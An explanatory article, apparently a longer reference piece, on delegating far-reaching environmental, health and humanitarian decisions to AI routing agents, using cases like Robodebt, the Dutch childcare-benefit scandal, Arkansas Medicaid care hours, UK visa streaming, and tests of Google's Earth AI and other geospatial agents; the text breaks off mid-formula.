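# Delegating far-reaching decisions to AI agents in environmental, health and humanitarian policy

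## What is handed over, and to what kind of system

Delegating a decision to an AI agent means letting software decide something an official would otherwise decide, such as which districts get flood relief first, which clinics receive scarce tests, or which stretch of forest to close to clearing. Public bodies have used algorithms for decades, mostly to apply fixed rules or to give officials a score or a forecast. In September 2026 a working group of government officials wrote in *Governing with agentic AI*, a paper from the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), that AI systems are moving from answering questions and supporting decisions to pursuing goals, with a person who sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step.

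### Support, delegation and agents

In decision support, a system gives an official a score, forecast or recommendation, and the official decides. In delegation, the official lets the system decide, wholly or within limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating means passing on authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job. This raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

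The line between the two is less clear in practice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains when federal rules on automated decisions apply, counts a decision as partly automated if a system supplied a score, a summary or an intermediate finding, even when an officer makes the final call.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by planning and using tools, without a person spelling out each step. A tool can be a web search, a database, a flood model or a payment system. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses the term "agentic AI" only for sets of coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over long periods with little supervision.

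A routing agent splits a question or task into parts and chooses which model, dataset, tool or person handles each one. The models, tools and subordinate agents that receive the parts are its specialists. Engineers often use "routing" more narrowly: *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as assigning each query to the most suitable language model in a pool, weighing performance against cost and delay. In public policy, the specialist may equally be a person. Tomašev and colleagues point out that ride-hailing software already allocates jobs to people and sets their performance targets.

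The scale of the delegated decision also matters. A case-level decision concerns one person or file, such as a visa application, while a policy-level decision sets a rule, budget or priority for many people. Canada's directive covers decisions that can affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. It excludes systems that support policy decisions, for which the government only suggests voluntary compliance.

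Agents blur this distinction. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that once a system takes sequences of actions under delegated permission, an executive may be approving a policy for a whole class of actions. Control then depends on limits the executive sets beforehand, on monitoring and on the handling of exceptions. The argument is theoretical, but an official who lets an agent settle ten thousand files does make one policy-level decision in place of ten thousand case-level ones.

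An invented case helps distinguish these terms. A disaster agency has 2 million dollars that it may release before a flood arrives, and a forecast shows high water in a river basin within days. Paying now would let families move their animals, store food and leave in time, but if the flood never comes, the agency will not have that money for the next basin. The agency gives the question to a routing agent, which picks a forecast model, a population dataset to estimate how many people live in the water's path, and the districts that would receive money. The agent then sends a proposal to the agency's director, who signs or refuses it.

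### Questions, files and resources

A routing agent can send a question to a model or dataset, a file to an official or a queue, and a resource to a place or a patient. In each case, that choice affects the outcome before anyone signs off on a decision.

*EuroFlood* (2026), which presents a searchable archive of floods observed by satellite, compares the archive with a modelled flood map for the Belgian city of Liège. The map shows where water could go in a flood of the size expected about once in ten years, an area with 16,705 buildings. The archive shows no water there during the disastrous floods of July 2021, because the flood in the Vesdre valley rose and drained away before a suitable satellite passed. An agent that took the archive as a record of everything that flooded would report zero buildings, and a reader could not tell from that figure that the satellites had missed the flood.

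Models of the same type can also give different results. *Comparative Analysis of TELEMAC-2D Models on Agricultural Flood Damage Estimates* (Garin, Cassan and colleagues, 2025) compared damage estimates from two models of the river Garonne in France. The models' settings and their treatment of terrain data both affected the estimates, but how much depended heavily on a few vulnerable fields.

The best-documented case involving files is at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which uses a tool called the Complexity Application Routing Solution to label each visit-visa application complex or non-complex. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the tool labelled 896,185 applications complex between January 2024 and June 2025, or 21.2% of the total. On most visa routes, complex files go to Executive Officers and the rest go to more junior staff. Daily targets for visit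 visas ranged from 22 to 35 decisions on complex files and from 35 to 80 on the others. Over an eight-hour day, that allows six minutes per file at the highest target and more than twenty at the lowest.

The Home Office maintains that the tool does not make decisions. Staff told the inspectors that they judge every application on its merits. The inspectors agreed that the tool saves effort, but concluded that its routing affects how much scrutiny an application receives. The labels are based on more than 200 risk profiles for visit visas alone, and a senior civil servant authorises each one. Those profiles are policy-level decisions, even though they are applied to individual cases.

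An earlier British tool rated visa applications red, amber or green. Officials decided every application, yet about 99.5% of the green ones succeeded and only 48.59% of the red ones, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). A tool that sorted applications well would produce a gap even if the colours did not influence officials. In *HO Response Entry Clearance Operations Croydon and Istanbul*, the Home Office rejected the view that the colour determined the result, because officers had to assess every application regardless of its rating.

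According to EIN, an immigration-law information service, inspectors were confident that officers did not refuse red files automatically. They were less sure that officers weighed every green file on its merits, given the daily targets and the near-total approval rate. The lawyers who challenged the tool also described a feedback loop. Refusals counted as "adverse events" against a nationality, and enough adverse events could put that nationality on a list that triggered automatic red ratings. Red files were in turn refused more often. The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated and dropped it in August 2020 before a court could rule.

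The choice of data can directly determine who receives resources. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) tested five widely used population maps against dam builders' counts of the people they resettled from 307 rural areas in 35 countries. All five maps undercounted these people, by between 53% (WorldPop) and 84% (GHS-POP).

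Suppose the flood agent splits the 2 million between a town and a rural district in proportion to their populations. Each has 10,000 people, so each should get 1 million. If the map counts the town correctly but undercounts the rural district by WorldPop's average error, the district would get about 640,000. With GHS-POP's average error, it would get about 280,000. These errors are averages over several decades, two thirds of the sites are in China, and WorldPop's undercount had shrunk to about 32% in its map for 2010, so the real loss today could be a good deal smaller, but the rural district would still get less than its share.

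In health work, the direction of the error depends on what the agent is distributing. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?*, a simulation study of urban Namibia, notes that undercounting a neighbourhood's residents can inflate both its vaccination coverage and its infection rate, because both are divided by the number of residents. An agent that sends vaccinators where coverage is lowest would then pass over the neighbourhood, while one that sends test kits where infection is highest would favour it. Similarly, when an agent helps allocate a single hospital bed, the choice of risk score can determine which patient waits, even if a doctor confirms the ranking.

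### A ladder of delegation

Engineers have long ranked degrees of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Five levels are enough for public decisions.

At the lowest level of delegation, the system informs a decision, for instance by summarising an applicant's circumstances for an officer who judges eligibility. At the next level it recommends a decision, such as approving or denying a benefit claim it has reviewed. Both examples appear in the Government of Canada's list of activities that fall under its directive.

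At higher levels of automation, the system acts unless someone stops it. The Maeslant Barrier, a pair of gates each 210 metres wide, protects the Rotterdam area from storm surges. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, says in *Maeslant Barrier* that it closes automatically when the forecast water level near Rotterdam exceeds three metres above the national reference level, which is about mean sea level. This threshold is a trigger, a level agreed in advance that starts an action when a forecast or measurement crosses it. Staff watch the process and can intervene by hand. Rijkswaterstaat's *Stormvloedrapport 101 van 21 en 22 december 2023 storm Pia* records that the barrier, completed in 1997, first closed automatically at its normal trigger level during the storm of December 2023. The agency had therefore delegated this decision to the system for 26 years before the system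 first made it under those conditions.

On the fourth rung, the system acts and then reports. A benefits office might let a program approve and pay claims, then give an officer a list of the payments to review the next morning. On the top rung, the system acts alone. For example, a program rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that minimum age, and nobody reviews the individual refusals.

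That last program needs no AI, and a system's rung is generally a poor guide to how capable it is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how far an agent works without its user, and can do so independently of its capabilities. They describe one agent, with the same model, tools and research request, at five levels of autonomy, ranging from one where the user directs all the work to one where the user only observes. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy under this definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

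The rung also doesn't specify what kind of output the official receives. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) object that a label like "suggesting" covers both a single risk score and several paragraphs of text. Their paper, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sorts public-sector systems into five technical classes, from hand-coded rules to agents.

One agent can have different levels of autonomy for different decisions. In the flood case, the agent only recommends the payment, because the director has to sign for it. But it chooses the population map on its own, unless someone has told it to ask first. An agency that described this agent as advisory would be right only about the payment.

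### What makes a decision far-reaching

A far-reaching decision affects many people or a large area, is hard to reverse, and depends on value judgments as well as facts. Feedback also matters, because an agency cannot correct an AI system if it learns late or never whether the system's decision was a good one.

Canadian departments already have to measure part of this with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a compulsory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk. It covers effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and the answers place a system on one of four impact levels. Duration and reversibility also count. An earlier wording ranged from decisions that are "reversible and brief" to those that are "irreversible and perpetual". Tomašev and colleagues use a similar list for delegated tasks in general, and include how hard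 it is to check the result and how far success is a matter of preference.

An environment ministry might use an agent to propose which blocks of old forest to open to farming. A block can be cleared in weeks but will not grow back within the careers of the people who approved the clearing. The loss of species may become apparent only years later, after the agent has applied the same reasoning to other blocks. How much farm income would justify that loss is a question of values, so it cannot be settled with a more accurate map of the forest.

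A health ministry that allocates scarce tests during an outbreak may get no feedback on its decisions. Districts with few tests report few cases, which makes it look as if they needed few tests. Visa control has a similar problem. Tuckett remarks that it is hard to prove that refusals work, since nobody sees what the refused applicants would have done. The ministry must also choose between testing the people most likely to die and testing those most likely to infect others. Epidemiological evidence can show the consequences of each choice, but it can't determine which is better.

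The flood payment combines these difficulties within a few days. It reaches thousands of households, and the agency cannot easily get the money back. If the flood comes, no one will see how the same families would have managed without help. More of the people at risk may live in the town while the poorest live upstream, and a better forecast would not settle who should come first. An agent that ranks districts by the number of people in the flood's path has already chosen to put the town first, and the director can disagree only if the proposal makes that choice clear.

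## Algorithms already used in public decisions, and what agents change

How much a director can find out about a proposed decision depends partly on the technology behind it. Rystrøm and colleagues sort public-sector systems into five classes on this basis, separating two systems only if the technical difference changes what an official, a citizen or an auditor can do, such as inspect the logic or contest a result. A more accurate model of the same type stays in the same class. They compare the classes on transparency (whether the public can inspect the logic), explainability (whether officials can give reasons to the people affected), non-discrimination, the state's capacity to run the system, and accountability.

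### Five classes of system

In a hand-coded system, programmers write the decision rules themselves. Florida, Texas and California have used such systems to determine who qualifies for benefits. An expert can trace a result back to a rule, and every applicant faces the same rules. But thousands of rules can interact in ways that nobody fully understands. Discretion also moves from the caseworker to whoever turned the policy into code, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. Readable rules can also discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule denying benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which could shut out women who took maternity leave.

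In a glass-box system, the computer derives the rule from past data, but an expert can still read it. Such a rule can fit varied cases better than a fixed one, and auditors can check each variable. However, the data may reproduce old inequalities in new decisions, and a simple model can reach acceptable accuracy by fitting the majority while fitting everyone else poorly. It also becomes less clear how responsibility is divided among the people who supplied the data, designed the model and used the score. One result is a "moral crumple zone", where the official nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they barely controlled.

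Black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, also learn from data, but even experts can't usefully interpret what the systems have learned. Agencies use them because they handle images and other unstructured material well. Auditors have to test them by varying the inputs and observing the outputs. An official can't easily confirm that a decision met the legal requirements, and the person affected gets an approximate explanation at best. Bias is also harder to locate. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down applications mentioning women's colleges, and no single rule contained the bias. However, agencies typically train these models themselves, so they still control the data.

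General-purpose systems, such as large language models, usually come from outside companies that train them on broad data rather than for one administrative task. An agency can adopt one without specialist engineers, but it can't fully inspect the training data. It also shares responsibility with several firms that each control only part of the system. The model can write a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised business owners on regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this to the city's failure to test the model on the actual task.

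Agentic systems are usually built around a general-purpose model. Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, originally a hand-coded chatbot, so that it can query government data and eventually coordinate the agents of different agencies. Agents could make it much easier for citizens to claim services, but could also overload offices with requests. It is hard to predict which administrative tasks an agent will do reliably. The agency has to monitor the agent while it works, because the agent may act several times before anyone checks the result. It is also harder to hold one person responsible for a whole course of action than for a single decision.

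Researchers in public administration often overlook these differences. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that 50 (55%) gave too little detail to show which class of system they had studied. They also found that 31% motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they examined, and 41% drew wider conclusions than their evidence supported. The true rates may be higher, since the second reader of each paper could remove a criticism but not add one. Nineteen papers clearly studied black-box systems, eleven studied general-purpose ones, and none studied an agent. Selecting papers by citations favours older topics, so studies of agents may exist outside the sample, but most of this literature's findings concern older technology.

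### Debts, fraud checks and care hours

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a simple calculation, in a scheme known as Robodebt, to look for people who had under-reported their wages while claiming benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the fortnights of the year, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that the reported figure was right, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

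Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system divides her earnings by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so it counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. To clear herself, she needs payslips or bank statements, possibly from years before, because the checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge remarked that it should have been obvious that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

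The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Around 202,000 of the 648,000 class action members had debts that officials had instead worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence. Comparing tax records with benefit claims could therefore lead officials to real overpayments, but the government was wrong to treat a mismatch as a debt whenever the person failed to disprove it.

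In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might conflict with the law, which was based on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The budget package containing the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

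The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme after heavy public criticism and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. An appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the government continued the practice until November 2019, about two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method broke the law.

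APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's regulator of banks and insurers, repeats the Royal Commissioner's finding that the tribunal, the Ombudsman and two other oversight bodies had not really hindered the scheme. The government withdrew the debts it had calculated by averaging, promised to refund what it had collected, and agreed to pay A$112 million in 2021 to settle the class action. The Royal Commission then published thousands of internal documents, and in June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Part of it is for people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

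The Dutch tax authority used a model to classify applications for childcare benefit by risk. One input was whether the applicant had a second nationality, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of European privacy fines. Amnesty International (2021) reported that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were then falsely accused of fraud. The authority asked them for more evidence of their entitlement but refused to say what was missing or which information it thought was false.

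Rystrøm and colleagues think the model was probably a black box. A readable model would not have helped these parents much, because the authority would not explain its decisions. Nationality also mattered outside the model, and deleting it as a variable would have left the inspectors' own records in place. At the end of 2016 a childminder agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax employee had listed parents' second nationalities in an Excel file, according to NL Times' *Investigation launched into ethnic profiling at Dutch Tax Authority*. Complaints from that agency and a daycare centre led the data protection authority to investigate. The regulator concluded that inspectors should not have used second nationality to decide whom to investigate, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

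NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the Dutch tax authority still held dual-nationality records for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, although it should have deleted them in 2014. Far fewer people faced accusations. A parliamentary inquiry found that algorithms had played a key part in the scandal, which brought down the government in 2021. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator nevertheless concluded that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

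In January 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to calculate how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state had previously relied on a nurse's professional judgement. The algorithm used answers to a questionnaire, for example about whether someone needed help with eating. Almost half of the beneficiaries then had their services reduced, according to *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. People who sued over the change put their own average cut at 43%, according to Justia's summary of an earlier state ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

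Arkansas had a reasonable case for using a standard method, since the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. But the contractor that installed the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and this error cut the hours of hundreds of people. The error came out only because Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, took the state to court, according to The Markup (2020). A federal judge had meanwhile found the state's notices deficient and ordered the state to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's care.

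In May 2018 a state court barred the algorithm until the department adopted it as a rule with proper public notice. The department could not return to nurses' judgement, because a federal official wrote that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state brought in a different tool in 2019. Afterwards, three people who had appealed went without care for two or three months, although Medicaid rules required the state to continue care during a timely appeal. The department conceded that this was a mistake. Lawyers for the three alleged that the department's computers were set to cut services no later than ten days after a notice. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023).

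### Scores and maps that leave the decision to staff

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a statistical score to help staff screen child welfare cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool rates a family's risk of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Behind the score is a logistic regression, a standard glass-box method, which the designers fitted to past child welfare records. It multiplies each fact about a family (x) by a weight (b), adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p:

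log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

For instance, a yes-or-no fact with a weight of 0.7 would roughly double the odds for a family it applied to, all else equal. An auditor can look up that weight and ask whether it is defensible.

An auditor can't tell from the weights whether the past records are a good guide to risk. If a county had investigated poor families more often, its files would contain more findings against them, and a model fitted to those files could give them higher scores even if they treated their children no worse than others did. Rystrøm and colleagues use the Allegheny tool to illustrate a readable model, but determining whether it has protected children or burdened innocent families would require comparing what happened to families with and without the score.

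The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, uses HungerMap Live to see where hunger is worst. The first version, launched in January 2020, monitored food security in more than 90 countries and used AI to fill gaps in the data, but it could predict little. Version 2.0, released in April 2026, added forecasts that draw on rainfall deficits, flood risk, market prices, conflict and nutrition. UN News reported in August 2026 that WFP staff had used it to identify urgent need in Burhakaba, a district in Somalia. The agency then gave food assistance to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children.

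Staff still decide which communities to help first and whether those communities need cash or specialised help against malnutrition. The forecasts do not replace assessments on the ground. WFP's head of analysis in Somalia says the system let the agency act before conditions grew worse. This is plausible but hard to check without a similar district where staff worked without the system.

HungerMap informs decisions rather than making them, but those decisions are far-reaching. In Somalia, where 6 million people face crisis levels of hunger, WFP can reach only one in ten of those in need. When aid is that scarce, a list of priorities largely determines who gets nothing. Robodebt and the Arkansas algorithm produced a result for each person, with a name and an amount, whereas a community that HungerMap wrongly rates as safe may never learn that it was rated.

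### What a routing agent changes

A routing agent belongs to the agentic class, but it can use systems from all the other classes. In a single run, the flood agency's agent might use a hand-coded payment formula, a glass-box poverty score and a black-box flood model. Explaining its proposal then means explaining each of these systems and why the agent chose them.

| System | Who fixes the rule, and when | Same input, same output? | What officials can explain | How fast an error spreads | How a person can appeal |
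|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Officials and programmers, before use | Yes, until someone edits the code | The rule and each step | To every matching case at once | Show that the rule is unlawful or the data are wrong |
| Glass-box | Designers choose the data and method; training sets the weights before use | Yes, until retraining | The weight of each factor | To every case the model scores | Dispute a factor, its weight or the data |
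| Black-box | Designers choose the data and method; training sets the internal rule before use | Usually, until retraining | An approximation | To every case the model scores, with fewer visible signs | Dispute the data or the result, or present tests that show bias |
| General-purpose | A supplier trains the model; the agency writes instructions | Not reliably | A written reason that may differ from the real basis | Potentially to every office that uses the model | Ask an official to decide afresh and give reasons |
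| Routing agent | The agency sets the goal and limits; the agent chooses methods during the run | Not reliably, since the route, tools and data can also change | The route, if the agency has kept a record | Through several actions before anyone checks | Challenge the decision and the route, if there is a notice and a record |

The entries for routing agents are based on how such systems work, not on studies of agents in government. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and a forecast or database may return something new an hour later. An agency can reduce this variation by keeping the model version, settings and data fixed, but it then loses some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent.

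Variation also makes errors harder to repair. Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to everyone, so once the government accepted the fault, it could identify the averaged debts and cancel them. A routing agent might use a poor population map for one district and a good one for the next. To find the districts where payments were wrong as a result, the agency would need an audit trail, meaning a record of the steps, data and tools that lets others reconstruct each decision.

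Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that human review at the end of an agent's work comes too late, because someone has already settled the goals and trade-offs. His hypothetical example is a city platform that sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra police record more incidents, so the platform sends still more police. Each step looks reasonable to a reviewer who sees only that step. In his account, earlier systems avoided this problem because officials still visibly made a decision themselves.

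Robodebt doesn't fit that contrast. Its decisive choice also came early, in a Cabinet proposal that didn't mention the averaging, and an official who later checked the arithmetic on a single debt would have found nothing wrong. Even in the simplest system on record, then, the rule needed examining before anyone applied it, and the same is true of agents. But an agent may have no such rule to examine beforehand. Suppose the flood agent needs to know how many people live in a rural district in March, when thousands of seasonal workers are there, and it has only an annual average. If it uses the average, it repeats Robodebt's mistake with population instead of income, and no official has approved the method. The agency could forbid annual averages, but only if it foresaw the problem.

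Treating silence as agreement is another risk. Australia treated a failure to produce evidence as proof of a debt, and Arkansas cut care even when people objected. An agency could make a similar mistake by letting an agent finalise its ranking unless a district objects within 48 hours. The districts with the fewest staff would be the least likely to reply, and they may well need the money most.

The Arkansas case also shows how an agency can lose the option of returning to its earlier method. After the state had replaced nurses' discretion with an algorithm, federal officials ruled out that discretion, so a court order against the algorithm left the state with no approved method. An agency that hands flood planning to an AI agent might be in the same position if its analysts have left or its donors insist on the automated method.

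Findings about the technology itself transfer less well to agents. Many studies of black-box systems assume that the agency trained the model on its own data and that the output is one number. A routing agent normally relies on a supplier's model and can produce pages of persuasive text, so Rystrøm and colleagues doubt that results about officials' reliance on scores will hold for it. Publishing the Allegheny model's weights makes its score open to audit, but the flood agency's director would learn very little from an agent's weights about why it chose one population map over another.

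The biggest difference, however, is in the kind of decision. In the Netherlands, Australia and Arkansas, the people who exposed the faults had received a bad decision themselves or worked with those who had. They had letters, case files and a decision to appeal, yet the Australian scheme still ran for more than four years. When an agent ranks districts for flood relief, residents of a low-ranked district receive no letter. They may know that no money came, but not that a map undercounted them. The agency would have to look for such errors itself, for example by sending staff to a sample of low-ranked districts.

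Financial errors are also easier to reverse than other kinds. Australia could refund the money it had collected, but it couldn't undo the distress. Arkansas could restore care hours, but people had already spent months without help. A ministry that finds a fault in its agent's choice of forest blocks after they have been cleared has no comparable way to reverse the loss.

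## How a routing agent turns a policy question into an answer

The flood agency wants to know which districts should share its 2 million dollars before the river rises. No single model or database can answer that, so its routing agent has to combine several. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides et al., 2025) describes an agent Google has built to do this for questions about places and the people who live there. The agent runs on Gemini, Google's large language model, and can use weather and flood forecasts, satellite images, maps and population statistics.

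### From the question to the proposal

Suppose the agency asks Earth AI's agent how to divide the money among the people at risk in the basin this week. The agent first has to parse the question into things a computer can look up. "The basin" becomes an area with boundaries, "this week" a range of dates, and "people at risk" a number. GeoFaham, a disaster-analysis system from Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, records such details in a structured list before it plans anything. Danish, Hacheme and colleagues (2026) explain in *GeoFaham* that this reduces mistakes such as searching within an administrative boundary when the question is about the flooded area. But the list can only record one reading of the question. If the agency cares most about the poorest households and the agent writes down "all residents", the proposal will favour the town even if every later step is correct.

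The agent then plans to get a flood forecast and the district outlines, lay one over the other, count the people inside the overlap, and divide the money. The order matters because each step uses the results of earlier ones.

For each step, the agent picks a specialist. Earth AI has five expert sub-agents. One handles weather, floods and cyclones, and another handles population statistics. A third finds datasets in Google's archive of satellite and environmental data, and a fourth trains small prediction models on the spot. The fifth searches the web when the specialised sources lack the information. Earth AI also has tools for locating places and analysing images. If the statistics service has no figure for a poor district, the agent may take one from a news article and put it in the same column as another district's census count.

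Next, the agent passes each specialist its inputs. Google's flood service forecasts the area a river will cover, along with the flood's severity and probability. Comparing that area with a district requires the district's boundaries, so one of the tools converts the place name into an outline on a map. The agent must also decide how probable flooding has to be for a district to count, which is itself a policy choice.

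When a result comes back, the agent checks it. Earth AI's agent works in a loop of planning, running models or fetching data, and then reflecting on the outcome. GeoFaham's checks are more explicit. An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, makes three checks before each hand-over:

- It confirms that the earlier steps this one depends on are complete.
- It confirms that every input exists as a stored result. A flood map that the plan merely expects does not count.
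- It confirms that the inputs fit together, for example that they cover the right dates and that their map coordinates allow a valid measurement of distance.

If a check fails, the orchestrator can replan, for example by widening the range of dates, trying another set of satellite images, or sending the step to a different specialist. Replanning lets the work continue but can change what the answer means. An image taken a few days later might be free of cloud but show no water because the flood has already drained away, as it had at Liège.

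Finally, the agent writes the answer, and in doing so it can settle something the question left open. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Cazares, 2026) describes an example from Google's public-sector division in which a disaster manager asks which neighbourhoods a hurricane damaged most. The agent finds where the storm came ashore, fetches recent satellite images, has an image model pick out the buildings, and grades the damage to each one. It then ranks census tracts by their number of damaged buildings, although the manager never said whether "most damaged" meant the number or the share. A tract where the storm damaged 300 of 5,000 houses would therefore rank above one where it damaged 200 of 210.

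Cazares wants such agents to have an audit trail, rules about which decisions they may make alone, and a lock that prevents action in critical cases until a person confirms the findings. With an audit trail, the manager could discover that the agent had ranked tracts by number rather than by share. But a person who confirmed the findings without thinking of shares would probably see nothing wrong, because the count was accurate.

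### What Google's tests measured

Bell and colleagues published two tests of the agent in October 2025. The first had 100 fill-in-the-blank questions, such as which US county had the most PhDs per head. Experts had verified the answers. The agent averaged 0.82 over five runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with standard tools for web search, Google Maps and running code, averaged 0.50.

The score of 0.82 includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of answers that were right. A number within 10% of the correct one earned full marks, and a number that was 40% off still earned 0.6. On questions that mostly required looking something up, the agent scored 0.91 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.67. On questions that required analysis, the agent scored 0.74 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.33. The agent scored 0.64 on analytical questions about weather and the environment, which are closest to the flood agency's. Both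 systems used Gemini 2.5 models, so the agent's lead probably comes more from better tools, data and instructions than from a more capable model.

The second test used ten prompts about crises such as floods, hurricanes and wildfires, and ran each one ten times. The agent averaged 0.87 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.38. Both averages exclude a prompt about unemployment after a hurricane, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero every time because it couldn't find the official figures.

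Unlike the first set, these crisis scores mostly measure the agent's reasoning path. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each response against a checklist that covered whether the agent had used authoritative data, had a clear process for choosing areas, and gave the answer in the requested form. The checklist didn't cover whether the forecasts came true.

One question was which postal areas in Matanuska-Susitna Borough, Alaska, officials should warn about a flood forecast for 2 September 2025. In the response that Bell and colleagues reproduce, the agent named three areas and received full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro named eight and received half marks. Only two areas appeared in both answers, and for one of those, Skwentna, the average household income was $52,239 in one answer and $82,744 in the other. The checklist required more than one area but fewer than all of them, without specifying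 which, so an answer could receive full marks and still name the wrong areas.

The checklists also somewhat favoured Google's agent. The grader's instructions gave Google's own flood data as the example of an authoritative source on floods, and the agent could query that data directly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had to rely on web searches. Several checklists gave partial credit for other sources, which reduced the advantage but didn't remove it. This part of the gap reflects access to data more than reasoning, but it is real, since an emergency manager would also prefer a direct forecast to a news report.

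The average also hides how much the runs varied. On the Alaska prompt, the agent scored 1.0 in eight runs and zero in two, for a mean of 0.80. If those ten runs are typical, an official who asks once has a one-in-five chance of getting a useless answer.

Whether the forecasts are accurate enough depends on what the agency wants to do with them. Bell and colleagues report on a model that predicts which buildings a hurricane will damage. Three days before Hurricane Ian reached land in 2022, it would have predicted 2,575 damaged buildings in their dataset, 3% more than the true number of 2,496. In a separate test on several hurricanes, using the storms' actual paths, the model found 60% of the damaged buildings, and only 57% of the buildings it flagged were damaged. The total can still be accurate because the buildings wrongly flagged and the damaged buildings missed nearly cancel out. If Ian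 is a fair example, an agency could use such a model to decide how large a relief fund to set up, but it would make many mistakes if it used the model to choose which households to pay.

### Contracts between agents

*GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, June 2026) tested routing more directly. It is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its 2,921 tasks cover deforestation, damaged buildings, flood mapping by radar, evacuation routes that avoid floodwater, and hazards such as drought and wildfire. The reference answers come from fixed computer procedures that anyone can rerun, so the benchmark can test whether an agent's figures are right as well as whether its reasoning looks sensible.

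They also built a team of agents to do the tasks. An orchestrator plans the work and assigns it to three specialists, one for map operations, one for interpreting images, and one for calculations and planning. The specialists never communicate with each other directly. In many earlier systems, the orchestrator only gave a specialist a written description of the job. The specialist could return something plausible but spatially wrong, and the system had no way to detect the error.

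Hasan and colleagues replaced the note with an "execution contract", which has six parts. In the flood agency's case, a contract with the map specialist might contain:

1. **The subgoal:** find the parts of each district that the river will flood on Thursday.
2. **The context:** the agency's question, the basin and the date.
3. **The type of output:** a map layer, as opposed to a single value, a file or a piece of text.
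4. **The required evidence:** the flood forecast and the official district boundaries.
5. **The format:** an outline and an area in hectares for each flooded part.
6. **The conditions for finishing or failing:** stop and report a failure if the forecast doesn't cover the whole basin.

The contract leaves the choice of tool to the specialist. It defines a set F of acceptable actions, namely those that satisfy the required output type, evidence and format. If the specialist takes action a, the violation test is

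v = 1 if a is outside F, and v = 0 otherwise.

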